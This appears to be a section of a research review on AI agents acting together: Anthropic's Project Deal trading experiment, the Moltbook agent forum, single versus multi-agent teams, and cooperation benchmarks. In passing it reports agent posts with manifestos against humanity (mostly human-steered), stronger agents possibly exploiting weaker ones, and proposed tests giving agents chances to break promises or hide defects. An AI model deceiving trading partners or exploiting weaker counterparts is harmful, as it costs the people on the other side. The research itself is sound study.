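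### Real goods and unequal agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let agents trade their real belongings. Each received $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed every participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Agents built on Claude then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting their users. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to exchange the goods.

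Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which the deals were only simulated. In the real market and one of the others, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants learned that the models differed only after they had completed a survey.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
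|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is fair to both | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

Having the weaker agent cost its user 12 or 13% of the average $20.05 price per deal. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from the Opus run and 11 preferred those from the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance.

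The price differences only move money between buyers and sellers, so they don't make the group richer, and the advantage would disappear if everyone had Opus. The extra deals could benefit the group, because both sides presumably prefer a trade to no trade, but Opus agents may also have reached the best items before Haiku agents did. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged 199. This comparison is rough because one of those three was also all Opus, but it gives no sign that stronger agents increased trade overall.

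The experiment assigned models to people at random, so it is good evidence that a stronger agent helps its own user. It can't show whether agents made people better off than they would have been without them, because people didn't trade for themselves in any version. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service, which suggests they saw some value in it. However, they were volunteers at the company that makes the product, and the survey didn't test whether they would actually pay.

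Anthropic could get closer to measuring welfare with the kind of data it already collected. Its interviews asked about the lowest price a seller would accept and the highest a buyer would pay. If those limits are $10 and $25 for a lamp, the trade creates $15 of value at any price in between. Comparing the total value created in each market with the total in a market where people bargained in person would show whether the agents increased it. This measure would also give less weight to bad purchases than a count of deals does, such as the snowboard one agent bought for a user who already owned an identical one.

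The traders were colleagues, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A seller who misdescribed a bike would have had to face the buyer at work. Agents that trade for strangers or companies would lack this restraint, and the gap between strong and weak models could be wider if the stronger side tried to exploit its advantage.

### A forum for agents

Moltbook, an online forum that opened on 28 January 2026, had no experimenter. Only AI agents were supposed to post, comment and vote there. Their owners ran them on their own computers through a free program called OpenClaw, using various language models. Within days, agents had founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity, which some observers took as a sign that machines were organising themselves.

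*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that people steered much of the activity. A security flaw let anyone post as any agent, and the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. An OpenClaw agent left to itself wakes up at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and a person who tells it to post immediately disrupts this schedule. To estimate the extent of the steering, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the time between an agent's posts by the average time. This ratio is near 0 for an agent that posts regularly and above 1 for one that posts very erratically.

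Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li treats the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. None of the six most famous episodes, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are rough, because technical faults or an agent's own settings can also make posting irregular. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular. This shows that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated the posts. Still, researchers can't assume that every post was an agent's own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as having no human users in the loop, but its results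 may partly reflect human behavior.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked directly for cooperation among 90,704 active agents over the first three weeks. Out of 60,045 technical discussions, they found 164, about one in 370, in which at least three agents exchanged at least five comments over half an hour or more. They scored each discussion for quality and counted 11 of the 164 (6.7%) as successful. The joint discussions scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than single-agent discussions of similar length and topic.

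The scoring exaggerates the failure. Code, tests and valid syntax make up 70% of the score, and the length and tone of the comments make up the other 30%, so a discussion that solves a problem in plain words can score at most 0.3, below the 0.5 required for success. Yee and Koh also point out that long discussions with many participants may be about harder problems. The finding that joint work is rare is more convincing than the finding that it is poor, although it too depends on what they chose to count.

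Other evidence suggests that the agents had few back-and-forth exchanges. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to an original post rather than to another comment, and that agents returned comments far less often than people do in social networks. Direct reciprocity, which sustains cooperation in repeated games, is unlikely to develop under these conditions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the interaction may be a superficial imitation of human behaviour online, though it leaves open the possibility that agents are social in ways that people are not.

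*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, reports many of the same statistical regularities as in human communities. The two findings are compatible because a few posts can attract most of the attention, as on any forum, even when participants don't help each other. Some resemblance to human forums would also be unsurprising if people controlled many of the accounts.

Moltbook is weak evidence that agents can't cooperate, because it gave them no shared task. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) contrasts it with incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents shared a hard task. These studies measured posts, replies and code, not whether anyone was better off. Yee and Koh's matched discussions come closest to a control condition, but they can't show what the owners would have achieved without the forum.

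### Teams and single agents

Agents that work on a shared task for one owner have no social dilemma, but they can still interfere with each other. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that teams often do little better than single agents on popular benchmarks. They identify 14 kinds of failure, including faults in system design and problems between agents. People who independently used this scheme to classify failures agreed closely. The final version of the paper comes with more than 1,600 annotated records from seven popular systems.

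A list of failures can't show whether a single agent would have done better. A fair comparison has to account for cost, because several agents usually read and write more tokens, the pieces of text that models process and users pay for. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget, across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark.

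The results depended on the task. In financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. This is a relative change, so a success rate of 30% would rise to about 54%. In web browsing, teams without a coordinator did 9.2% better. In a planning task where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse. Splitting a fixed budget leaves each agent less for reasoning, and agents lose information when they summarise their work for each other.

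Team structure also affected how mistakes spread. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their work, and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked it. This agrees with the earlier study of faulty agents, in which teams coped best when one member could compare several answers.

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt when it succeeds more often. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested whether the rule holds when agents serve customers. Their agents handled airline, retail and telecom requests in about 7,950 conversations with a simulated customer. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a team of three did, with one agent planning and talking to the customer, one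 using the database and one advising on company policy. Yang and Shi limited the team's tokens based on how many the single agent used.

The rule didn't carry over. In the main analysis, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team also didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, though preventing such errors is the main reason to have a second agent check the first.

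However, the team had a serious handicap. Its planner never saw the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used, and about three quarters of the planner's orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly. Yang and Shi had planned to fix such a fault and repeat the experiment, but they tried the fix only on a small scale. A better-designed team might have lost by less, or won. The results also depended on which language model played the customer. In one case close to the 45% mark, switching that model turned a tie into a 10-point advantage for the team.

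Single agents have also done well in other tests with equal budgets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that they matched or beat teams across three model families on questions that require combining several facts.

Speed is the clearest advantage of a team. In *RoboTeam* (2026), agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol control many robot arms at once. A single agent and three kinds of team each completed between 27 and 29 tasks, but within six hours the teams had completed 22 or 23 and the single agent 14. On tasks that both completed, teams were typically 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast. Teams used more tokens, largely because their agents had to read each other's messages. A team with a central coordinator exchanged 471 messages on a typical task. A team that added agents only when there was work to share exchanged 184 and was only slightly slower.

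The single agent in these studies is a good control condition, and much of the research on cooperation has no control as clear. But the studies compare task completion, not welfare. Yang and Shi come closest to measuring a benefit to people, because success in their study usually means that the customer got what the company's policy allows. However, the customer was a language model, and nobody asked real customers whether they were satisfied.

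### Do game scores predict behaviour elsewhere?

A game can still be useful if models that cooperate in it also cooperate when deployed. But GPT-4-turbo's success in GovSim's fishery scenario didn't carry over even to its pasture scenario, so researchers can't assume that results from a table of payoffs will hold in a marketplace.

Instructions may also work differently in deployed agents than in games. In the games described earlier, telling a model to be aggressive could reduce cooperation from almost full to none. In Project Deal, people who asked their agents to bargain hard were no more likely to sell their items and didn't pay less for what they bought. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. These studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a prompt's effect in a game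 is a poor guide to its effect in a negotiation.

Tewolde hopes to extend CoopEval to richer settings, including agentic markets and situations in which players can't see everything that happens. Researchers could then test directly whether a model's game score predicts its behavior in a market. They could randomly assign models with known scores to real buyers and sellers, give the agents opportunities to break a promise or hide a defect, and compare each model's score with how often it kept its promises and what people on both sides gained.

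CoopEval's six models would be too few for this, because even a correlation of 0.8 between game scores and market behaviour would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 25 models, the number Affonso tested in repeated games, a correlation of 0.4 would be significant. The experiment should also include a market where people trade without agents, to show whether the more cooperative models leave people better off than having no agent.
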